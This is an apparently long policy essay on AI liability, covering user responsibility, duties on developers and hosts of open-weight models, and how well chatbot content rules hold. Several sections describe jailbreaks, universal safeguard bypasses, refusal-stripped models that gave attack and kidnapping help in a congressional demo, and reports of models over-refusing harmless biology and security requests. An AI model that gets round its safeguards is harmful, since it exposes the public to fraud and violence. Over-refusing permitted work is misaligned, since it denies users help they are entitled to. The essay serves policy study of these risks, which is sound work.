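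The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes up part of this position. It recommends that Congress stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. The law firm Proskauer concludes in *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* that this would break the chain of liability between a model's maker and its users but fall short of full immunity. Texas has already enacted a similar rule. Under its AI law, a person is not liable for someone else's prohibited use of the system, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act Enacted*.

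### The RISE Act and professional users

Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed a narrower kind of user responsibility, which concerns licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers. In June 2025 she introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. If a doctor asked a chatbot about a drug dose and a wrong answer made the patient ill, the patient could not sue the developer over the error, provided the developer had met the bill's conditions. The patient would have to seek compensation from the doctor instead. The bill counts any company that markets an AI product under its own name as a developer, so it would protect many operators too.

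To qualify, the developer would have to publish a description of the model's training data, tests and limitations, along with the instructions that shape its behaviour. It would also have to warn professionals clearly about known failures, which comes close to supplying the missing manual. If it did not update these documents within 30 days of discovering a serious new failure, it would lose its immunity for later harm caused by the delay. The immunity would cover ordinary carelessness but not recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill's definition of an error even includes false output whose harm a reasonable developer could have foreseen.

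In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), the senator denies that the bill grants blanket immunity and calls professionals "ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make". Her case is stronger than the case for holding users in general responsible, because a doctor has the training to question a strange dose, already owes the patient a duty of care, and usually has insurance that can pay. Few people who use a chatbot at home have such training, duties or insurance, and the bill would not give developers immunity for harm to them.

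The bill has made no visible progress. On 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as only introduced. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), shows no co-sponsors. The bill was meant to take effect on 1 December 2025, which has passed.

Other proposals in Congress take the opposite approach. Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act would make both developers and those who deploy AI liable for harm. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies. In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed making it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

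### Four kinds of harm

Blaming the user makes the most sense when the crime is against somebody else. The man knew that his message was false, and the woman never agreed to the risk. Neither Mill nor Scanlon would protect him. Some bills in Steptoe's tracker are aimed at people like him. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act would raise the penalties for financial crimes committed with AI, and the DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims of sexually explicit forgeries sue those who knowingly make or distribute them.

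Punishing the user is compatible with a duty on the operator. In autumn 2026 a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They were thinking partly of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. If someone asks an agent to test the security of their own website and it breaks into another company's, the user may not be guilty of the crime against that company.

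Holding an adult user responsible for self-harm means that nobody else has to pay compensation, since it can hardly mean punishing the user. This is reasonable when an adult asks about the dangers of a ten-day fast, gets an accurate answer with a warning, and goes ahead. Mill thought that someone about to cross an unsafe bridge should be warned and then left to choose.

But Mill made exceptions for children, for the delirious and for anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly. The last exception would cover many people in a suicidal crisis. The University of Utah's *John Stuart Mill* observes that he did not address whether the state may stop a competent person's suicide, so his authority does not extend to that case. An operator usually cannot tell from a few messages whether an adult is competent, which is a reason to pause and offer help rather than stay silent or flatly refuse.

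Mill was also less sure about people who profit from encouraging others to harm themselves. He left open whether the state could punish the keeper of a gambling house but not the gamblers, and he accepted special restrictions on alcohol sellers because they gain from drunkenness. An operator of a companion chatbot who earns more the longer a lonely user talks is more like the gambling-house keeper than the chemist.

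**Harm to a child user.** The case for user responsibility is weakest here, and many of its supporters do not extend it this far. Mill's principle applies only to adults. The White House, which would shield developers from penalties for other people's crimes, still wants Congress to require AI services to include features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation for minors, though without open-ended liability. OpenAI has argued misuse in court after a teenager's death, but a fifteen-year-old who breaks a company's terms still lacks an adult's judgement. A parent might bear some responsibility if they knew about the chatbot and could have intervened. If a child uses a chatbot to harm someone else, for example by writing threats to a classmate, it makes sense to hold the child responsible to the limited extent that the law usually does.

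Suppose a woman looks up a local plumber, and an AI summary falsely claims that he was convicted of theft, so she hires someone else. She did nothing wrong and did not ask for the false claim. The plumber, who loses the work, may never have used a chatbot. Bhardwaj, in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, reports that on 9 June 2026 a Munich court ruled that Google can be liable for false claims in its AI summaries. The court reasoned that a summary is Google's own statement, whereas search results point to statements by others. The ruling can be appealed. Bhardwaj argues that without such a rule, readers alone must work out what is true.

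The woman can still be culpable if she knows the claim is false and repeats it, or if she is a lawyer who copies it into a court filing without checking it. In both cases she has done something beyond asking a question and believing the answer.

### Private use and the cost of detecting it

The threat of punishment deters people only if they expect to be caught. Suppose a man earns $2,000 from each fraud and the police catch one fraud in a hundred. The fine would have to exceed $200,000 to make fraud unprofitable. He probably couldn't pay that much, so the state would have to threaten prison or catch him more often.

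Monitoring how people use models at home could catch more misuse, but a model on a laptop can run offline, so there may be no internet traffic to inspect. The state would have to monitor the computer itself. Howard quotes the AI policy researcher Yo Shavit on a related problem, enforcing rules about who may train powerful models. Shavit wrote that complete enforcement would require "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers", and considered this ethically unacceptable. Monitoring private use would be at least as intrusive. It would also expose the records of a clinic that runs its own model to keep patient data confidential.

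Supporters of user responsibility can reply that the police don't need to see the model in use. The woman can report the fraud, her bank can trace the payment, and a judge can issue a warrant for the man's laptop. Investigators would do the same if he had written the message himself. This works reasonably well for a large theft by someone nearby, but badly when he lives abroad or takes small sums from thousands of people who never complain. A chatbot makes it much easier to defraud that many people.

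Mill suggested instead that sellers of poison record each buyer's name and address, the quantity sold and the stated purpose. This would place little burden on honest buyers and make it harder for poisoners to escape detection. A model repository could keep a similar register of downloads, but unlike poison, a model can be copied, so one registered person could supply any number of unregistered users. A register would be more useful for hosted chatbots, which users cannot copy. Even a law that held only users responsible might therefore need to give operators a duty to record who their users are, and perhaps what they ask.

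## The case for duties on those who publish, host and serve open models

Neither a duty on operators nor a register of their users would affect someone who runs a model with its safeguards removed on his own laptop. Supporters of a third view would therefore place duties on those who make such models available to him: the developer, the modifier, the repository and, if he uses a paid website instead, the inference provider. Many modifiers are volunteers who post under pseudonyms, but the other parties are mostly companies that regulators can locate and penalise.

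This view doesn't excuse operators. A legislature could protect the girl by regulating her companion chatbot and also make it harder for the man to find a substitute for ChatGPT.

### A demonstration in Congress

In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives tried stripped models at a closed-door briefing. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), Politico's account as reprinted by the House Committee on Homeland Security, reports that terrorism researchers backed by the government had asked two models to plan an attack on Washington's celebration of the country's 250th anniversary. The ordinary model refused, and the stripped one gave step-by-step instructions. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress, and in under three seconds it gave an answer that included suggestions about where to look. Representative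 Andy Ogles was struck by how many of the tools were available off the shelf.

The briefing showed that stripped models are easy to get and answer such requests, but it is much weaker evidence that the answers are dangerous. Few politicians can judge whether instructions for a bomb would work, and a list of places where members of Congress appear may contain little that people couldn't find with a search engine. A burdensome restriction on publishing models requires evidence that the models add to what criminals can already do.

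### Testing a model before publication

Most duties on developers would have to apply before they publish the weights. One set of proposals from the counter-terrorism field starts with common safety tests for all new models, open or closed. Specialists in crimes such as terrorism and fraud would design the tests and publish the results. They would measure how readily a model complies with harmful requests separately from how much its answers add to what someone could find by searching. A model that complies with every request but gets the chemistry wrong needs a different remedy from one that usually refuses but gives accurate chemistry when it complies.

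Under the same proposals, a developer that wants to publish a model's weights would first try to remove the model's guardrails and report the results. If the guardrails were easy to remove and the model was highly capable, the developer might have to restrict or cancel the release. OpenAI did something similar when it trained a deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss, but the test was voluntary and OpenAI set the threshold for failure itself.

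Nobody has yet shown convincingly that a developer can publish a capable model whose guardrails withstand tampering. If every model fails the tampering test, the result won't help a regulator decide which models to allow. The regulator would need to know what each model can do without its guardrails.

A regulator would also have to choose a standard. OpenAI compared its dangerous version with open models that people could already download, which is sensible for a single release. But suppose the regulator lets every developer publish a model up to 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available. After fifteen releases at that limit, the danger would have doubled, even though every developer had followed the rule. A fixed ceiling would prevent this, but once a foreign company has published a model above it, the ceiling denies people a domestic equivalent without keeping the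 capability from anyone.

Staged release would give developers time to find problems while they can still fix them. A company might offer a new model only through its own servers for several months, then let selected researchers examine the weights, and publish them last. The weights can leak during the middle stage, as happened with LLaMA within about a week of Meta's release to approved researchers. A leak is less likely during the hosted stage because the weights stay with the company, but that stage has to last long enough for problems to appear. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI offered its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service for eleven days before publishing the weights. That may be long enough to notice a serious security flaw, but not to learn whether teenagers become dependent on the model.

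A government could go further and require a licence to publish a powerful model. Under a testing duty, a developer may publish once it has done the tests, but under a licensing system it must wait for permission. Licensing gives the regulator a chance to stop an irreversible mistake, but also power over who may compete, which was one reason Howard opposed licensing AI development in 2023.

Developers can also write restrictions into their licences. A term that forbids removing a model's refusals would do little to deter a fraudster, but it might let the developer sue a company that openly sold a version without them. A law could give developers a reason to sue, since the term has no effect on such a company unless they want to enforce it.

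### Liability for altered versions

Developers could be held liable for what people do with altered versions of their models. A developer that publishes weights today knows that somebody will remove the model's safeguards. It is also usually richer and easier to find than whoever altered the model, so a victim has a better chance of getting compensation from it.

But a developer that gives its model away has difficulty covering this cost. Suppose people download a model ten million times, and one download in a million leads to $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, or $1 per download. The developer can't add that dollar to its price, as a company selling access to a hosted chatbot could, and it can't tell which downloaders will cause harm. It might stop publishing, even if the model was worth far more than a dollar to the average user.

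Holding the developer liable could also seem unfair, because whoever modified the model deliberately removed its safeguards. Negligence would be easier to defend than strict liability. The developer would pay damages if it had published the model without checking what it could do without those safeguards, or had ignored an alarming result, but not simply because someone later misused the model.

California's legislature tried to settle some of these questions in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. This duty extended to altered versions, unless someone else had spent more than $10 million on further training and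 so become the developer. Stripping a model of its safeguards costs far less than that, so the original developer would still have owed the duty for a stripped version. The bill also required developers to be able to shut down the copies they controlled, but not other copies.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. His main objection, which was not about the bill's treatment of open models, was that a law confined to the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones could be just as dangerous. The man's fraud supports Newsom's point, because a small model can write his message. The bill would not have covered the fraud anyway, because it was about catastrophes.

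California passed another AI safety law in 2025. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the state traded away safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

Some of the difficulty comes from how bills are drafted. Slater (2026) points out in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that many bills assume one company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens next. A developer of an open model could not obey a law that required it to monitor every user. In recent California debates, open-source developers identified such mismatches and persuaded lawmakers to change the bills. Slater thinks the changes preserved openness without abandoning the safety goals, but worries that open-source communities often lack the expertise to take part in legislation.

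### Removing or gating stripped models

A repository could remove stripped models, or it could gate them by requiring people to identify themselves and give a reason before downloading. Removal would mostly hinder casual users, who are most likely to use the off-the-shelf tools that worried Ogles.

A repository can easily find models stripped of their refusals while modifiers advertise them. If it deleted every model whose description promised no refusals, modifiers would write vaguer descriptions. The repository would then have to test uploaded models, perhaps by sending each one a few hundred harmful requests and counting the refusals.

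Such a test could not distinguish a stripped model from one whose developer never taught it to refuse. The original LLaMA would probably have failed it, although nobody had stripped that model and researchers had good reasons to study it. A ban on every model that answers harmful requests would therefore cover much more than stripped models. A legislature could instead target people who remove refusals and share the result, but then the repository would need to know a model's history as well as its behaviour.

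Gating avoids some of this trouble. It would admit a researcher studying why refusals are so easy to remove, who can identify herself and her university, and would probably keep out a teenager looking for a companion without rules. An approved person could still share a copy, so gating makes sense as an obstacle to casual use but not as a barrier against organised crime.

### Checks by inference providers

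The last counter-terrorism proposal would extend duties along the supply chain, especially to inference providers, which would make proportionate checks on customers who run stripped models at scale. Suppose two customers each want to run a large stripped model for thousands of users. One is a security firm that tests banks' defences and can show contracts with the banks. The other gives a false company name and promises on its website never to ask what its users are doing. A provider could accept the first and refuse the second without reading any user's messages.

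This duty would affect large models most. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware. A criminal who wants to run one must usually rent computing power, and the provider can ask questions.

Providers also differ in how much they know. Some offer a set of models and process each request, so they know which model a customer is using. Others rent out processors and let customers load whatever software they like. These providers would have to inspect their customers' machines to find a model stripped of its safeguards, which would expose a clinic's patient records as well as a fraudster's messages. They could more reasonably verify who their large customers are and act on complaints about them.

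A related rule in SB 1047 would have required companies with large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing to train a model the bill covered. Running a model stripped of its safeguards takes far less computing, so a rule to catch people doing so would apply to many more customers, nearly all of them honest.

### A company that sells a stripped model

One business can be both a modifier and an operator. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a start-up in Palo Alto, California, that advertises AI that "doesn't say no". The start-up removed the refusals from GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had published in August 2026, and was selling the modified version by the end of that month.

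The start-up says the model will do the offensive cybersecurity work that others refuse. There is legitimate demand for this, because companies hire testers to attack their systems before criminals do. Wright thinks it is courting programmers annoyed by cautious models. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, many customers complained that it declined harmless requests about biology and cybersecurity. But Wright calls it reckless to solve that problem by removing the safeguards altogether. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations found it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

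A spokesperson for the start-up told Wright that its models will not generate text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. If the company can block those subjects, it can presumably block others, so it cannot easily argue that removing a model's safeguards put the output beyond its control.

A legislature could regulate this company without adopting the third view. The company has a known address and offers a chatbot to the public, so an ordinary duty on operators could cover it. The duty of care that Maloney proposed in November would probably have little effect on it, because that duty concerns harm to minors and the company's customers are mostly professional programmers.

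Reasonable care is harder to define for such a business. If it had to refuse every request that could help a hacker, it would have nothing to sell. A better rule would let it answer those requests after checking who the customer is and whether they have permission to attack the system in question. It would also have to keep records and close the accounts of customers who lie. The start-up could then serve the bank's security tester and turn away the man with the fake message. If the start-up moved abroad to escape the rule, duties on inference providers would become more useful, since it might still rent its computing from an American company.

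### The SAFE AI Act

The federal government has so far asked little of developers of open models. In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary system under which the largest developers would submit new models for a government safety check before release. According to Wright, the system exempts all open-source models, for which a check before release matters most.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer propose compulsory rules for frontier models, the most capable ones, in their SAFE AI Act. Under the bill's outline, developers would have to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work, with outside checks and civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The government could use emergency powers to stop a model that posed a serious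 and immediate danger, and states could pass stricter laws. The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December (Targeted News Service, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer Release Discussion Draft Text*, 2026).

The sponsors did not mention open-weight models in their November statement, and these powers would work very differently on them. If people used a downloaded model to attack hospitals, its developer might first hear of the attacks from the news. An emergency order might stop the developer from publishing another version and American companies from hosting the old one, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. For open models, protection would therefore depend mostly on the outside check before release.

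A law limited to frontier models would also have little effect on the man's fraud, because any model that can write his message will still be able to write it when it is years behind the best models.

### What open weights are good for

In July 2026, 32 technology companies and industry groups signed a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. More than 250 organisations eventually signed it, by Slater's count. *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, summarises the letter. The signatories concede that altered versions of the models are difficult to trace or reverse, but they think the benefits justify the risk.

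One benefit of open models is lower cost. A clinic can use a small, cheap model to sort its appointments and reserve an expensive one for difficult work. It can run the small model on its own computers, so patients' records can stay there and the clinic doesn't depend on a single supplier that might raise prices or withdraw the product. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that in December the Business Software Alliance, an industry association, made a similar appeal and said that companies across many sectors benefit from lower AI costs.

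Open weights also help people who study or defend computer systems. Outside researchers can examine a model's behaviour and find faults its developer missed. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers to simulate attacks and practise their response. They add that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe. If most hospitals relied on two hosted models, a fault in one could affect half of them at once.

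Many of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and Microsoft rents out computing power. Companies on the other side have interests too. Techdirt's Mike Masnick noted in July that Anthropic had not signed the letter and had never released an open-weight model. Anthropic said it did not want a ban, but Masnick argued that the restrictions it favoured would remove most of what makes open models valuable.

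The benefits are a strong argument against banning publication or making developers pay for every misuse, but a weaker one against duties aimed at models stripped of their safeguards. The clinic can get low costs and privacy from a model that still refuses to write fraudulent messages. Security testers need fewer refusals, but they can prove who they are. Checks on large customers of inference providers would not affect the clinic if it used its own computers.

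Opponents also point out that people can remove safeguards from closed models, not only from those with published weights. Some companies let customers pay to train a hosted model on their own examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that a few dollars of this customisation could undo the safety training of a commercial OpenAI model. But the altered model stays on the company's servers, where the company can inspect the training examples, filter the answers and close the account. The opponents' point is a good reason to give companies that sell customisation a duty of their own, but not to exempt those that publish weights.

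### Foreign developers

Much of this debate assumes that the developer has to obey American law. Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models, and all of them are Chinese. An American court could order one of their developers to pay damages, but the money would be hard to collect from a company with no American assets. If American developers stopped publishing while Chinese ones continued, the man would still have his model. The July letter's signatories warn that restrictions could drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*).

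That might leave some users worse protected. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites US government tests in which it was much easier to bypass the safeguards of DeepSeek's models with prompts than those of American models. The difference matters to a teenager whose companion chatbot runs on an unaltered Chinese model, but much less to someone who downloads a version with most of its safeguards removed, whichever country it came from.

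Foreign developers are a serious obstacle to duties on publication but a smaller one to duties on hosting and serving. The Manhattan Institute notes that Amazon, Microsoft and specialist firms such as Together AI and Fireworks can offer Chinese open models to their customers. American law can reach these companies even when it cannot reach the developer. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work after a developer loses control of its weights, if the government applies them at the right points.

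Hedlin would make safer American open-weight models a national priority, and the Manhattan Institute suggests a way to get them. The leading American companies want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. Under the Institute's proposal, companies that used the exemption would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. Businesses that now choose Chinese models, partly because American releases are irregular, could then plan around American ones.

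Supporters of duties on developers could accept much of this, because the independent evaluation is close to the test they want. They would need to insist that evaluators examine a version with its safeguards removed, since even an American model that refuses everything dangerous at release may have lost all its refusals a week later. They might also object to the schedule, which would pressure evaluators to approve a model by a certain date. A steady supply of better American models would help a business that wants an alternative to Qwen, but it would also give modifiers better models to work with and could give the man a more persuasive fake message.

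## How well content rules hold on hosted chatbots

The man needs a model stripped of its guardrails only if a hosted chatbot refuses him and he can't get round the refusal. The first premise of the futility argument is that he can get round it. Tests published since late 2025 show that skilled testers nearly always get past a hosted chatbot's guardrails. But most of the testers are very different from him, and the work takes anywhere from a few minutes to many hours.

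### One plain request

The simplest test of content rules is to ask for something harmful. In a July 2026 pilot study, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use technology, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Each test was a single written request and answer, with no follow-ups or retries. Some requests stated a harmful purpose, some gave no purpose, and some presented the user as a researcher.

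The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it anyway. Around a third of all responses gave help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack that an ordinary web search would not have found. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about planning and avoiding detection. The organisation suspects that developers built their guardrails around the questions they expected.

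Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers kept the technical content the same but changed the stated purpose from harm to research. Developers may have intended part of that rise, since they want real researchers to get answers. But a chatbot can rarely check who is asking, so someone who lies about their purpose gets the same help. Even with a stated research purpose, more than half of the requests failed at the first attempt.

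These figures are weaker evidence about ChatGPT or Claude than they may seem, because the overall rates pool four closed models with 23 open-weight ones. Two of the open-weight models had already been stripped of their safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Leaving them out would raise the outright refusal rate from 57% to about 61%, assuming every model supplied the same number of responses. Claude was one of the two safest models in the pilot, but the other, Falcon3 from Abu Dhabi, has open weights.

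The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had listed. Its director wrote up the results and used them to argue for more such testing. He regards the figures as a minimum, because a real user who is refused can try again.

### Ten attempts, or seven hours

Repeated attempts make it much easier to get past a chatbot's safeguards. An earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they get ten attempts. That rate came from AI developers and had been falling slightly. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a guardrail that blocked 93% of single attempts would still fail about half the time against someone who made ten.

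Another approach is to measure how long an expert needs to bypass the rules. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Testers looked for a universal bypass, one that works on many forbidden requests, in this case about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to bypass the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public. The later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, because the expert had to invent a new bypass.

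The Institute found a universal bypass in every system it tested. The bypassed systems answered about as accurately as similar models with no guardrails, so attackers lost little accuracy by using a bypass.

In its July 2026 account of GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that the Institute had found universal bypasses for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to close the ones reported to it, but the Institute expected to find more like them. Unlike an ordinary attacker, the Institute could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the monitoring system's reasoning, and it saw immediately how the filters had classified each message. These results show that the guardrails could still be bypassed, but not that they had become weaker since the seven-hour result, because the subject and the access differed from the earlier tests.

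Two months later OpenAI reported a large improvement with its Astra model. The table shows OpenAI's figures for the share of bypass attempts that failed in a fixed set of tests.

| Subject of the forbidden request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
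| Cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% |

Fixed tests overstate how well defenses hold, because real attackers change their approach when it stops working. OpenAI therefore also gave four private testing firms about a month with GPT-5.6 and a further period with Astra. None found a bypass of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, which required the model to remain capable of the forbidden task. OpenAI's own searches did find new bypasses that produced help with attacks on software, and the company says it has taken steps against them.

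In an outside check, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Harmful requests were about half as likely to get through. But the new model also refused nearly 5% of harmless requests, up from 1%, which makes it less useful to honest biologists.

### Which guardrails companies choose to strengthen

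Content rules hold best at a few companies and on a few subjects. The UK AI Security Institute found that some recent systems could be bypassed with basic methods anyone could look up, while others took specialists many hours to bypass. In July 2026, British and American government testers found that the guardrails on the hosted version of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did nothing to stop it from attempting to develop software attacks.

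The Institute found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance. The Institute attributes the strength of guardrails mostly to the effort and money that companies put into them. This counts against the futility argument, because it suggests that weak guardrails are not an unavoidable property of the technology and that a legal duty to put more effort and money into them could strengthen them.

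The same finding is less encouraging about fraud, because biological misuse is among the most heavily defended subjects. The Institute says that bypasses are often much easier to find elsewhere, and it found that systems answered some malicious requests without one. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 has a two-stage filter that scans every conversation, but only for content about biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The man's fake message from a supposed son belongs to neither category. OpenAI has other rules and ways of enforcing them, but the seven hours of expert work needed for a bypass in biology don't show that getting such a message would take as long.

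No bypass test measures how often a chatbot fails to recognise an ordinary conversation as dangerous, which is the important figure for the girl with the companion chatbot.

### Anthropic's release pause

Anthropic has decided that its present filters are not good enough for its next models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay on 30 November and tied it to better filters against misuse.

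The essay also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the company's latest model. Amodei said no specific incident prompted the delay, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The pause is fairly good evidence that Anthropic means what it says about its filters, because holding back a product costs money and the company had sold shares to the public only eleven days earlier. It is poor evidence that today's chatbots are easy to bypass, because more capable models need better filters to keep the expected harm from rising. A filter that lets through one dangerous answer in a thousand may be acceptable for a model that can write phishing emails but not for one that can break into a hospital's network.

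### Why no filter can be perfect

Part of the difficulty of enforcing content rules would remain however hard operators tried, because the same text can be harmless or harmful depending on what someone wants it for. A fake message meant to deceive someone could appear word for word in a play, so a filter that checks only the words has to allow both uses or block both.

Knowing more about the user can help operators apply content rules. OpenAI gives verified security professionals a version of Astra with looser restrictions. Astra completes 92% of test requests to build a working demonstration that a software flaw is exploitable with this access, compared with 2.4% without it. Anthropic similarly releases one underlying model in two forms, and the general version has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Both companies now rely partly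 on judging the user rather than the text. This suits security professionals, but a playwright has no obvious way to prove that he is writing a play.

A user can also split a harmful task into harmless parts. OpenAI's list of threats it plans for includes users combining permissible steps across several conversations, accounts or products. The company now allows its monitoring to include more context for users it considers high-risk, but it still cannot see what they ask another company's chatbot.

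Two theoretical papers describe these limits more precisely. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers filters that try to judge what an answer means, not just which words it contains. It assumes a model that can follow instructions and write computer programs. A long-established result in computer science is that no general procedure can determine what every possible program will do. Since a model's answer may be a program, no filter can correctly judge the meaning of every possible answer. The paper also shows that a user may be able to assemble a forbidden result from answers that are each permissible. It concludes that companies should treat the problem as one of computer security and not expect better machine learning to solve it.

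The first result allows for a crude filter that blocks every program it fails to understand. No dangerous program would get through, but the filter would also block a great many useful ones, and programmers would stop paying for the chatbot. So the theorem rules out a filter that makes no mistakes, but not one whose only mistakes are blocking safe programs.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied filters that have much less computing power than the models they guard. This is the usual arrangement, because a filter as large as the model could roughly double the computing needed for every answer. Using standard assumptions from cryptography, they proved that for some models there are harmful requests that the model can understand but no efficient filter can tell apart from harmless ones. They proved a similar limit for filters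 on answers in certain settings, and concluded that a filter outside the model, with no access to its internal workings, will never be enough.

Some companies have begun to monitor the model's internal activity. OpenAI's newer filters examine patterns in that activity while the model is writing an answer. If the patterns suggest harmful content, the system pauses the answer and runs a second check. Because such a filter can draw on the model's own processing of a request, it is less exposed to the problem that Ball and colleagues describe, though it does not stop every attack.

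Both papers prove worst-case results. They show that a filter will miss some harmful requests, but not that a fraudster is likely to find one, or how long that would take. A filter can still be useful without being perfect, just as a lock can.

### Experts and everyone else

The UK AI Security Institute's tests show that an expert can bypass a chatbot's safeguards. The futility argument depends on a much stronger claim, something close to "most people who try to bypass them succeed." The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a comparable bypass, but it did not test novices.

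Novices can sometimes copy a bypass instead of developing their own. Imagine that 1,000 people want a hosted chatbot's help with fraud and only ten could discover a bypass. The guardrail stops 99% of the group if those ten keep it to themselves, but only about half if one of them posts it online and 500 others copy it. The ten-minute result in the Institute's tests came from a weakness that somebody had already made public.

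How quickly the operator repairs a fault matters about as much as how hard the fault was to find, because a repair to a hosted chatbot applies to every user at once. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time searching for universal bypasses of GPT-5.6. At first, the best one it found let the model solve 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the guardrails running. After repairs, it let the model solve none, though the model would have solved 83% with blocking switched off. But the operator must first find or hear about a bypass, and a criminal who relies on one has a strong reason to keep it secret.

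Repeated attempts also leave a record, which can lead to a ban. The man might lose his account after twenty failed attempts, while a tester invited by the company can fail 200 times without consequence. He could open another account, but that takes time and perhaps another phone number each time. Real attackers should therefore be less successful than testers, though nobody has published a figure for the difference.

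Bengio and colleagues, however, describe a study that collected attacks from the public and recorded more than 60,000 successful ones, so the skill is not confined to a few government specialists. But people who enter such studies are presumably keener and more practised than the average fraudster, and the count of successes leaves out people who tried and gave up.

Operators would also need to agree on how to rate the severity of bypasses. Getting a chatbot to plan an attack on a power station is more serious than getting it to swear. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with outside partners, and OpenAI says it is working with others in the industry on a common rating system. Without a shared scale, one company can announce that testers found nothing serious while another reports dozens of faults that are no worse.

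### A trial with ordinary users

A randomised trial could measure how many people get past a hosted chatbot's content rules. A government testing body would recruit adults with no special experience of attacking AI systems and give them ordinary accounts, with the chatbot's filters and account bans working normally. Participants would have two hours to get help with a safe task that the chatbot treats as forbidden, and could use any advice they found online. They would receive a bonus for success, to reflect the fact that criminals are also motivated. A second group would attempt the same task with only a search engine. Graders would judge whether each result was usable without knowing which group had produced it.

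With 400 people on each chatbot, a success rate of around 10% would be accurate to within about three percentage points. The body would have to repeat the trial separately for fraud, weapons and cyberattacks, because results for one subject are a poor guide to another. It would also need to count needless refusals, or a company could get a perfect score with a chatbot that refused everything.

Part of this design has already worked in a study by the UK AI Security Institute. It compared non-experts writing a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, some using leading models and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible procedure were 4.7 times as high for those with the models. The study measured how much the models helped, while the proposed trial would measure how much of that help the guardrails keep from people who should not have it.

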